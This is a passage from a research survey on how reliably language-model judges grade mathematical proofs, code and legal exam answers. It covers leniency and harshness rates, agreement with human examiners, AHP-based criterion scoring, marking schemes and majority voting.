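A proof has no final answer to distract the judge, but a missing step can be just as hard to notice because every sentence that is there can look fine. One problem in *QEDBENCH* concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which has one vertex for each region of the drawing and one edge across each original edge. The dual has as many regions as the original has vertices, but only if the original is connected. Two separate triangles, for example, have six vertices, but their dual has only five regions. None of the five solvers stated this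 assumption, and the experts gave all five proofs 0.5. A Claude judge gave one of them 0.9 and praised its structure.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, studied how judges miss such faults when they have no reference solution, and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge repeats the flawed step word for word and accepts it, as GPT-OSS-120B did in one case with an invalid combination of inequalities. At other times, the judge supplies the missing justification itself and then credits the proof with it. One of their remedies uses the second pattern by telling the judge to repair the proof and then fail it if the repair was more than trivial.

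Judges may miss mistakes that they would make themselves, and three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues checked were least accurate on their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was 79.4% accurate on its own proofs and between 80.6% and 91.6% accurate on the other models' proofs. Weaker models should also miss more faults, and Naik and colleagues' four smaller judges accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two frontier models did. The two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

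When Gonzalez and colleagues let some judges write a critique, the judges often described a serious flaw and still gave a passing or overgenerous mark, so missed faults do not explain every undeserved mark. In the main runs, GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message. These marks are clearly undeserved, but they do not raise the model's leniency rate because they are below the pass mark.

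Judges also tend to assume that the problem statement is correct, which can make them too lenient or too harsh. One *QEDBENCH* problem asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra, and nearly all the judges gave 0.9 to supposed proofs of it. Another asked for a proof of an equivalence that holds in only one direction. When a solver gave a valid counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 marked the solution down to 0.75 for not proving the equivalence.

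Gonzalez and colleagues attribute part of the leniency to proofs that look impressive. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. These correlations are weak, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in marks, and a proof with more notation may be more complete. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect.

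### Correct programs that judges reject

The clearest evidence of harsh judging comes from code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen took more than 700 short Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one, so half the programs were correct. Five models read the task and one program and decided, without running the program, whether it met the requirement.

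The shortest of the three prompts required only a yes or no. The next also required an explanation after the verdict. With the longest, a judge that answered no also had to fix the program after explaining its verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct MBPP programs that each judge rejected.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
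| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

On the same benchmark, the judges accepted at most about 11% of the buggy programs. GPT-4o accepted 3.7% with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longer ones. But with the longer prompts, its balanced accuracy fell from about 80% to about 56%, and the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

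All five judges rejected more correct programs when they had to propose fixes than when they gave only a verdict. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and it made Mistral Small noticeably less harsh. All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so a judge that does no hidden reasoning decided before writing any explanation or fix. The instruction itself must have changed its verdict. The longest prompt gives further instructions only for a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer.

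Jin and Chen sorted the judges' reasons for 4,190 of these wrong rejections. In 48.2% of them, the judge claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, the judge added a requirement that was not in the task. A judge would do this if it rejected the correct leap-year function for accepting negative years, which the task never mentions. In 13.2%, the judge alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as < in place of ≤, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Judges rarely complained about style or speed.

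The written reasons did not always support the verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for contradictions between verdicts and explanations, and found 61 in GPT-4o's own judgments. In 93% of these, it rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, usually by accepting a program after describing a defect, much as the proof judges did. Even when GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy program, it identified the right kind of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

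Jin and Chen also tried to correct wrong rejections by running the programs. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, their software ran the original and fixed versions on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing, or made the program worse, the software reversed the rejection. Averaged over the five judges, wrong rejections on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, while wrong acceptances rose slightly. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which define a correct program, so much of the improvement was guaranteed. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a judge would do on code that has no tests.

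### Why proofs and programs seem to differ

Judges can be either lenient or harsh on code, even when the model is the same, so describing them as lenient on proofs and harsh on code is too simple. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, GPT-4-turbo passed half of the incorrect programs. GPT-4o is among the harsh judges on MBPP, but in Moon and colleagues' baseline test on contest programs it was much more likely to pass an incorrect program than to reject a correct one.

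The prompt is one proven cause. Naik and colleagues tried three grading prompts on olympiad proofs, and the one that required a strict check of each step made the judges reject far more correct proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Unless the strict prompt also made GPT-5.2 accept more flawed proofs, which is unlikely, its rejection rate for correct proofs must have risen by at least 54.6 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may object to a gap that a later part of the proof closes. So a prompt can make a proof judge as harsh as the code judges. Calling the judge strict seems to have much less effect, since both *QEDBENCH* prompts did so and the judges were still lenient.

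The mix of correct and incorrect work is a weaker explanation. A judge that sees one answer at a time has no information about how many of the others are wrong, and leniency rates are calculated only on incorrect work and harshness rates only on correct work. Leniency rates were also lower in Grayzel's set, where 71.5% of the proofs were failures, than in *QEDBENCH*. If judges passed work by default, they should have made the most errors in Grayzel's set. The mix does affect raw counts and average marks, as in the combinatorics results.

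The kind of mistake probably matters more than the number. Many of the buggy programs in Jin and Chen's study are correct programs with a fault inserted, such as a wrong operator or a missing condition. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o were more lenient on whole programs that models or people had written incorrectly on their own. Those mistakes may be harder to see, because the program's author missed them too. The failed proofs in *QEDBENCH* also contain mistakes of this kind.

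The two fields also define a fault differently. An expert can fail a proof for an unstated assumption, even if the theorem is true and the gap is easy to fill. A unit test checks only the output on the chosen inputs. A judge that applied the same moderate standard to both would look lenient compared with the experts and harsh compared with the tests. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a task description can allow more than one reading, so some of the rejections counted as wrong may be defensible.

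Experts and judges can also disagree about how serious a fault is. In Grayzel's full set of 1,000 proofs, all three cheap judges passed 45 that the experts had failed. The experts had given 32 of these a 4 or 5. The judges could not give those marks, so a judge that considered such a proof mostly right had to choose between 1, a fail, and 6, a pass. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 mark 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decision often depended on a technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

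Judges seem to fill gaps in a proof and grade the repaired version, which makes them lenient, whereas they seem to add requirements to a programming task and grade the program against those too, which makes them harsh. This would explain the contrast between the proof studies and Jin and Chen's results, but it is a guess, because none of these studies gave the same judges both proofs and programs under comparable prompts.

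## What is known about judging legal analysis?

Legal analysis is a little like a proof, in that the writer states a rule, explains its terms, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. Suppose a by-law bans vehicles from a park, and the city fines someone for riding an electric scooter there. One lawyer argues that a scooter is a vehicle because it has a motor and can injure people. Another argues that the ban is aimed at cars. If the by-law doesn't define "vehicle" and no court has settled the point, an examiner could give both answers full marks. In code, by contrast, if two functions disagree about whether 1900 was a leap year, at least one of them is wrong.

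Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, explains that candidates in German examinations have a legal right not to have a defensible, consistently argued solution marked as wrong. Examiners also may not penalise the same error twice, so a candidate who wrongly decides an early question can still earn marks for later steps that follow from that decision. In mathematics, by contrast, one false step can invalidate a whole proof.

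### Ground truth when graders disagree

Competent graders also give the same answer different marks. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exam scripts on the German scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks were within one point of the script's average.

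Ground truth depends on whose marks researchers choose as the reference. When 17 US law professors marked the same essays in 1968, one professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, according to Nagl, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. But an average can hide a legitimate minority view, and an LLM judge compared with an average has an easier target than a person compared with one other person.

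### BenGER

*BenGER* contains 596 German exam cases and 531 short legal questions, which Nagl and colleagues used mainly to compare 12 models. They tested their judge on 15 of the cases, which they had written themselves. They used three solutions to each case: one by a person working without AI, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. Three of five reviewers marked each of the 45 solutions without knowing where it came from. Whoever wrote the case also marked it, but was not blind and knew the intended solution. The five blind reviewers had roughly the training of law students around their first state examination, not that of senior lawyers.

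In *BenGER*, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a model solution and one answer. It scored the answer on ten criteria worth 100 points in total, including 20 for the correctness of the result, and the pass mark was 50. Its instructions were to credit defensible alternatives and not to penalise an error twice. Because the judge scored each criterion separately, *BenGER* does not test holistic judging.

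The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. On the 30 human-written solutions, including those written with AI help, the judge's mark was on average 10.8 points from the mean of the three reviewers. If the reviewers' marks follow a bell curve, a 23.9-point spread implies that a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from that mean, so the judge's errors were about as large as a person's. The judge's mean signed error was almost exactly zero, but its pass/fail verdicts agreed only moderately with the reviewers', with a kappa of 0.60.

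The judge's repeated marks for the same solution varied less than different reviewers' marks did. When it marked the same model-written solution three times, the standard deviation was about 3.5 points. That is still enough to matter near the pass mark, where three or four points out of 100 equal one point on the 18-point scale.

### Could the judge replace a reviewer?

Nagl and colleagues answered this with the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one reviewer at a time. For each solution that this reviewer marked, they checked whether the reviewer or the judge came closer to the other reviewers' marks. They then calculated:

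d = share of solutions on which the reviewer was at least as close − share on which the judge was at least as close

The judge gets an allowance of 0.15 because it is cheaper than a person. It wins against a reviewer if d is statistically significantly below 0.15. The winning rate is the share of reviewers the judge wins against. The judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5, so with five reviewers it needs three wins.

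Against one reviewer, for instance, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close on 68% of 19 solutions and the reviewer was closer on the other 32%, so the model clearly won. Against another reviewer, the figures were 48% and 52% on 21 solutions. The difference of about 0.05 is within the allowance, but 21 solutions were too few to rule out a true difference of 0.15, so the model did not win.

The table shows the results for all six judges. The last two columns give the mean signed error in points out of 100, measured against the blind reviewers' average.

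| Judge | Wins, human-written solutions | Wins, model-written solutions | Signed error, human-written | Signed error, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
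| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the test on human-written solutions, each with a winning rate of 0.60, and every judge failed it on model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues also ran a version that measures closeness to the case author's mark alone, instead of to the other blind reviewers, with an allowance of 0.20. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rates were the same in both versions, at 0.60 on human-written solutions and 0.00 on model-written ones.

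Both the passes and the failures are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Each reviewer marked only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, and a judge cannot win without enough data to support the result. A failure can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on the model-written solutions and passed on the human-written ones, even though, averaged over the five reviewers, it was at least as close as the reviewer on 64% of the model-written solutions and 54% of the human-written ones.

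GPT-5.4-mini seemed to be worse at grading model-written solutions than human-written ones. The correlation between its total marks and the blind reviewers' average was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones. For correctness of the result alone, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62. With only 30 human-written and 15 model-written solutions, drops of this size could be due to chance.

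### Other tests against lawyers' marks

In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of 340 Swiss law exams, the judge compared model-written answers with a professor's reference answer. According to Nagl, the judge passed the same replacement test against three experts, so a judge can pass on model-written work despite the failures in *BenGER*. However, the three experts agreed only moderately (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49), which made the test easier to pass.

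OAB-Bench, a Brazilian test, provides only limited evidence that an LLM judge can grade bar examination essays accurately. An LLM judge using the official points tables had an average error per item of between 0.04 and 0.28. But the test used only three candidates' scripts, all of which had passed, so it could not show whether the judge would pass a script that deserved to fail.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models sat the examination for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides public procurement disputes, and the real examining committee marked their work. Nagl reports that the committee gave three model-written judgments between 8 and 37 points out of 100 and failed them all for fundamental errors. An LLM judge given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored the same judgments between 85 and 90. Three texts are too few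 to establish an error rate, but a gap of about 50 points or more is much larger than the usual disagreement between graders.

Judges of legal answers can also be too harsh. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on questions about statutes, each with an official answer. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters had accepted and accepted only about 3% of those they had rejected. Many of the wrong rejections may have been of incomplete answers, since the judge sometimes failed answers that were correct but not specific enough. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and relevant documents, so their task was closer to checking answers against a key than to grading a legal argument.

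The strongest reported agreement between an LLM judge and human graders comes from Germany, and it depends heavily on the grading materials the judge receives. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 with both a sample solution and a marking scheme reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.91 with human marks in public law, as high as the agreement among the human graders. In criminal law it reached 0.60. Nagl reports 0.58 and 0.31, respectively, without either aid. The public-law result comes from only 16 scripts and the criminal-law result from 71, and the same aids lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a later model.

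Nagl summarises two US studies that bear more directly on whether asking for one overall verdict is at fault. In one, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mark 205 student scripts from four law exams. Its marks correlated with the professors' marks at 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's marking scheme. Asking for a separate score on each element of the scheme did no better than asking for one mark.

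In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers judged answers written at three quality levels. When they chose the better of two answers, their verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the order of the levels, compared with 0.15 when they scored the answers against a marking scheme. GPT-5.4 also did better when choosing between pairs, at 0.38 compared with 0.20. The researchers created the levels by prompting, which made answers better or worse in every respect, so an overall impression may work less well on real answers with mixed strengths.

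### When examiners split

The closest test of holistic judging on legal essays used a mock Thai bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded 15 essays. For each essay, every grader saw the same question, model answer and official grading regulation, and gave one overall mark from 0 to 10.

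On 12 of the essays, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as the three main judges did. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. The other three essays all answered the same question, and each reached the right result but failed to cite the statutory exception that decides the case. The regulation leaves open whether such reasoning is "unusable" or "good", and the examiners interpreted it differently.

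| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that 22 of the 26 models sided with the majority and that none consistently reproduced the strict reading. They counted a model as siding with the majority if it averaged 5 or more on these essays, although examiners B and C gave nothing below 6. Sixteen models averaged between 6 and 8, and several others look more like compromises. The finding concerns one omission and one strict examiner, so it does not show that models miss minority readings in general. Still, a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the average examiner will tend to reject any judge that shares a minority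 reading, even a defensible one.

GPT-5.4 Mini gave these essays scores of 7.5 to 8. It identified the reasoning as wrong or incomplete but rewarded the correct result. Similarly, some proof judges described a flaw and still gave a passing mark.

Eight of the models also took the exam. The three with the best results, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, also had the three highest average correlations with the three examiners, at 0.68, 0.64 and 0.57. This pattern resembles the link between solving and judging in mathematics, although the sample is tiny and the next model was close behind at 0.55. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that doing well in the exam did not make a model a better judge, but they measured how far each model leaned towards the majority, not how well it agreed with the examiners overall.

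### Order, length and authorship

Nagl surveyed work up to October 2026 and reports no direct test of position bias, verbosity bias or self-preference on legal answers. Nagl also reports no test of how LLM judges mark legal answers that contain defensible alternative solutions or follow-on errors, although handling these is central to fair marking in law.

A judge's agreement with human marks does not rule out verbosity bias, because human graders may have the same bias. Nagl cites evidence that law grades rise with length and legal jargon. In *BenGER*, the main judge gave many model-written solutions of more than 2,000 words low marks for depth and for applying the law to the facts, so length alone was not enough for a high mark, though it may still have helped.

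The evidence on self-preference is also indirect. Nagl and colleagues argue that judges show little preference for models from their own company, because all six judges ranked the 12 models in much the same order. They also point out that the main judge agreed less with people on model-written solutions. This does not support their argument, because a judge that marked some models' work too generously would also agree less with people.

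Their data contain one possible sign of self-preference. GPT-5.4-mini gave its own solutions an average of 58.6 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 56.1, while the other five judges all scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions 5 to 11 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's. GPT-5.4-mini did not show the same favour to GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company. Each average covers only 15 solutions, and the cause may be how the solutions were written rather than which model wrote them.

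### The law questions in JudgeBench

He and colleagues count legal analysis among the logic-intensive fields, but their discussion lists law among the recall-heavy subjects. Their evidence on law consists of 11 GPT-4o pairs and 11 Claude pairs. With direct scoring on the 1–10 scale, gpt-oss-20b judged 54.5% of the GPT-4o pairs and 36.4% of the Claude pairs correctly, and gpt-oss-120b judged 54.5% and 45.5% correctly.

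These figures look poor beside the same judges' results in mathematics, but the samples are as small as those for the other MMLU-Pro subjects. Across both sets, gpt-oss-20b gave 10 correct verdicts out of 22, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 27% to 65%. The samples are also too small to show whether scoring by separate criteria helps. On the GPT-4o pairs, gpt-oss-20b stayed at 54.5% when it scored by criteria and rose to 63.6% when both methods were combined, a gain of one pair.

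More pairs of this kind would narrow the range but would still provide little evidence about judging legal analysis. Each question has one correct option, so the pairs test whether a judge can recognise that option, not whether it can mark an essay in which either conclusion about the scooter is defensible.

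## Do marking schemes, separate criteria and repeated votes make judges more reliable?

He and colleagues tested separate criteria on all 620 pairs in JudgeBench, including the 22 law pairs. The usual argument for separate criteria is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. For example, a program might get a high mark for correctness because it is clear and well commented. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of the halo effect in people and of related effects in LLM judges.

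### How the analytic hierarchy process works

He and colleagues use the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Saaty devised for human decisions with several criteria. The judge rates how much more important each criterion is than each of the others, from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose that for a programming task it rates correctness over clarity at 5, correctness over efficiency at 3, and efficiency over clarity at 2. These ratings and their reciprocals fill a table:

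| | Correctness | Clarity | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Clarity | 1/5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Efficiency | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

He and colleagues take the weights from the principal eigenvector of this table. With three criteria, dividing each row's geometric mean (the cube root of the product of its entries) by the sum of the three means is easier and gives the same weights.

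The ratings may not fit together. If correctness is 5 times as important as clarity and 3 times as important as efficiency, then efficiency should be 5/3 ≈ 1.7 times as important as clarity, but the judge said 2. The consistency ratio (CR) measures such mismatches:

CR = (λ − K) / ((K − 1) × RI)

Here K is the number of criteria and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals K when the ratings are perfectly consistent with one another. RI is the average value of (λ − K)/(K − 1) for random ratings, about 0.58 for three criteria. In the example, λ is 3.004 and the CR is about 0.003. When the CR exceeds 0.15, the software adjusts the least consistent ratings, and if that fails, the judge has to rate the criteria again.

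The fuzzy version replaces each rating with a low, a middle and a high value, so a rating of 5 might become 4, 5 and 6. The judge also states its confidence from 0 to 1, and higher confidence narrows the range. A confidence of 0.5 gives 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The software calculates three geometric means for each criterion, averages them and rescales the averages into weights that add up to 1. If all three ratings in the example extend half a point on either side, the weights are still 0.65, 0.12 and 0.23 to two decimal places.

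The last step, which He and colleagues call DualJudge, combines the structured score with a direct overall score:

final score = α × structured score + (1 − α) × direct score, where α = exp(−7 × CR)

In the example, α is 0.98, so the direct score has little weight. If the judge had instead rated clarity over efficiency at 2, the CR would be 0.14 and α would be 0.37.

The CR depends only on how the judge rated the importance of the criteria, so it doesn't measure how well the judge assessed the answers. With invented marks from 0 to 1, the correct leap-year function might get 1 for correctness, 0.8 for clarity and 0.9 for efficiency, a weighted total of 0.95. The shorter, faulty function might get 1 for both clarity and efficiency. If the judge notices the error and gives the function 0.2 for correctness, its total is 0.48. If the judge misses the error and gives it 1 for correctness, the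 faulty function wins with a total of 1, and the low CR gives this wrong result nearly all the weight.

### The gains come mostly from weaker judges and from code

The table gives accuracy in per cent on all 620 pairs, with marks from 1 to 10. The last column combines the direct score with the ordinary AHP score.

| Judge | Direct score | AHP alone | Fuzzy AHP alone | Direct score and AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
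| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 87.2 |

The best result for gpt-oss-20b was 77.6%, a gain of 7.8 points, from combining the direct score with fuzzy AHP. Qwen3.5-35B gained nothing on this scale and about one point on the 1–5 scale. Ordinary AHP alone made both Qwen models less accurate, although He and colleagues conclude that AHP consistently beats direct scoring.

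The table shows which subjects the gains came from. Each cell gives the number of correct verdicts with direct scoring, then with the direct score and AHP combined. The MMLU-Pro figures are approximate because they come from subtracting the other groups from the totals.

| Judge | Code (73 pairs) | Mathematics (90) | Logic puzzles (149) | MMLU-Pro (308) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 58 → 67 | 69 → 75 | 113 → 121 | 193 → 214 |
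| gpt-oss-120b | 60 → 68 | 75 → 80 | 130 → 138 | 205 → 223 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51 → 65 | 80 → 79 | 139 → 138 | 243 → 239 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63 → 68 | 81 → 79 | 141 → 140 | 257 → 254 |

Every judge improved on code by 7 to 19 percentage points. The gpt-oss models improved about as much on MMLU-Pro as on mathematics, and the Qwen models became slightly worse at both. This is some evidence that direct scoring is a poor way to judge code, but it does not support the same claim about mathematics.

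He et al. suggest that separate criteria suit code because correctness, efficiency and style are different qualities. This explanation is odd for these pairs, because the label depends on whether a program passes its tests. Style cannot affect the label, and efficiency matters only if a program is too slow to pass.

### Structure or extra computation?

A judge that scores several criteria examines each answer several times. He et al. acknowledge the extra computation, but they compare their method only with a single direct score. They did not test whether averaging several direct scores would work as well.

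Ties could also explain the gain, because they are common in direct scoring but rare between weighted totals. He and colleagues show an example in which AHP breaks such a tie, but they do not state how they counted ties when measuring accuracy. If they counted ties as errors and gpt-oss-20b tied on 16% of pairs, tossing a coin for each tie would be enough to produce the whole 7.8-point gain.

Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of structure. Soumik had judges score five criteria in the same call as their verdict, so the extra computation was small. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points for the five judges, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the change was between −1.5 and +2.0 points for four judges, but −8 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

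*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared two matched prompts for checking answers against a reference text. One told the judge to split the answer into claims, and the other asked for an overall verdict with a rubric. On the question-answering set ASQA, the overall verdict was more accurate for all four judges, by 7.25 to 15.5 points, and used fewer tokens. Most of the difference in accuracy came from partly supported answers, perhaps because checking each claim in an answer does not reveal what the answer leaves out. On another dataset, splitting answers into claims was at least as accurate for every judge.

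Neither study isolates mathematics or code, and splitting an answer into claims is not the same as scoring it on several criteria. But their results are a reason not to assume that structure produced He and colleagues' gains. In Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues' law exams, too, separate scores did no better than a single mark with the same marking scheme. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, also warns that splitting up a judgment is not always better. Splitting is still useful for showing where an answer lost marks.

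### Marking schemes for proofs

Unlike general criteria such as clarity, a marking scheme written for one problem gives the judge information about that problem by listing the steps a correct solution needs. *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) found that rubrics written for each question made the grading of students' code substantially more accurate than general rubrics did. It introduced these rubrics as part of new multi-agent grading methods, so other parts of those methods may account for some of the improvement.

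Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions, which are a demanding test of marking schemes. Logical gaps made up 35% of the error labels, and misapplied theorems 23%. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%.

In the next table, each judge graded the solutions first given only the problem, then given a reference solution and the marking scheme as well. The figures are averages over repeated runs. Signed errors are in marks out of 7.

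| Judge | Kappa, problem only | Kappa, with reference and scheme | Signed error, problem only | Signed error, with reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.47 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.1 | +1.5 |
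| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | +1.0 | +2.9 |

Adding the reference and marking scheme helped the first three judges considerably but made the last four worse. Of the 14 models tested both ways, all except Gemini 3 Pro gave higher marks with the added material. Averaging 16 marks per solution produced the best results, which were 0.53 for GPT-5-mini with only the problem and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the reference and scheme, compared with 0.76 for the experts.

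Ospanov and colleagues attribute the worse results to small models, which they say match the wording of a proof to the scheme without checking the argument. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Kimi-K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. In one of their examples, experts gave 0 to a solution that starts from a wrongly defined graph. When shown only the problem, Kimi-K2.5 gave the solution an average of 0.69 and criticised the graph as a fundamental misunderstanding. When also shown the scheme, it called the graph a viable reformulation and gave full marks in all 16 runs. Even with the scheme, GPT-5-mini marked the graph in a solution to the same problem as wrong, but it still gave partial credit for later steps that depended on that graph.

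These are the most extreme examples, but they show a weakness of separate criteria that matters especially for proofs. A false definition at the start can invalidate every later step, yet those steps may still contain the theorem and technique that the scheme lists, and a judge that marks each item on its own will reward them. The grading prompt asked for points and a reason for each item in the scheme, so the experiment changed the format as well as the information. It therefore doesn't show how the weaker judges would have done with the same scheme and a request for one overall mark.

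The planted errors may also make schemes look less useful than they are, because a solution with a planted error keeps most of the structure of a correct one and so matches the scheme unusually well. On ProofBench, a set of model-written proofs marked by experts, giving Qwen3.5-27B the reference and marking scheme raised its kappa from 0.49 to 0.80. Schemes can therefore help a great deal, although these figures are not directly comparable with the table because the model graded the proofs without a long chain of thought.

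Training can help a judge use a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in 200 more solutions and trained two Qwen models to grade them. When the models had the reference and marking scheme, Qwen3.5-9B's kappa on ProofBench rose from 0.70 to 0.79 after training, but the larger model's only from 0.80 to 0.81.

A clearer marking scheme does not necessarily make judges more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) identified the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them without using any human marks. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before. None of the data appear to be proofs, but the result is a reason to be cautious about revising a marking scheme until the judges agree.

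### What repeated votes can fix

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of giving the right verdict on a particular answer each time it runs. If the runs are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the chance is 40%, the same formula gives 32%, so voting entrenches a mistake that the judge tends to make.

A judge with an average accuracy of 70% may have a 70% chance of being right on every answer, or it may always be right on 70% of answers and always wrong on the rest. In the second case, voting over repeated verdicts does not improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures where real judges fall between these extremes. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if the chance of a correct verdict is the same for every answer and 1 if repeated verdicts on an answer are always all right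 or all wrong.

One study sampled repeated verdicts at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, which covers general instructions rather than mathematics or code. The correlation between verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, the study's statistical model predicts that five votes raise an average accuracy of 70% only to about 71%. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

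Voting also made little difference on Olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.449 from a single run and 0.454 from the most frequent of 16 marks. The 16 marks were identical for 38 of the 48 solutions, and the judge gave about 1.4 points too many on average with or without voting. Ospanov and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which limits variation, but at a higher temperature the judge might still make the same mistakes most of the time.

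Noisier judges can gain more from repeated marking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa varied more between runs, and averaging 16 marks raised it from 0.59 to 0.68. Averaged over all the models, majority voting took 16 times the computation of a single run and improved kappa by only about 5% when the judges had the reference and scheme.

### Panels of different judges

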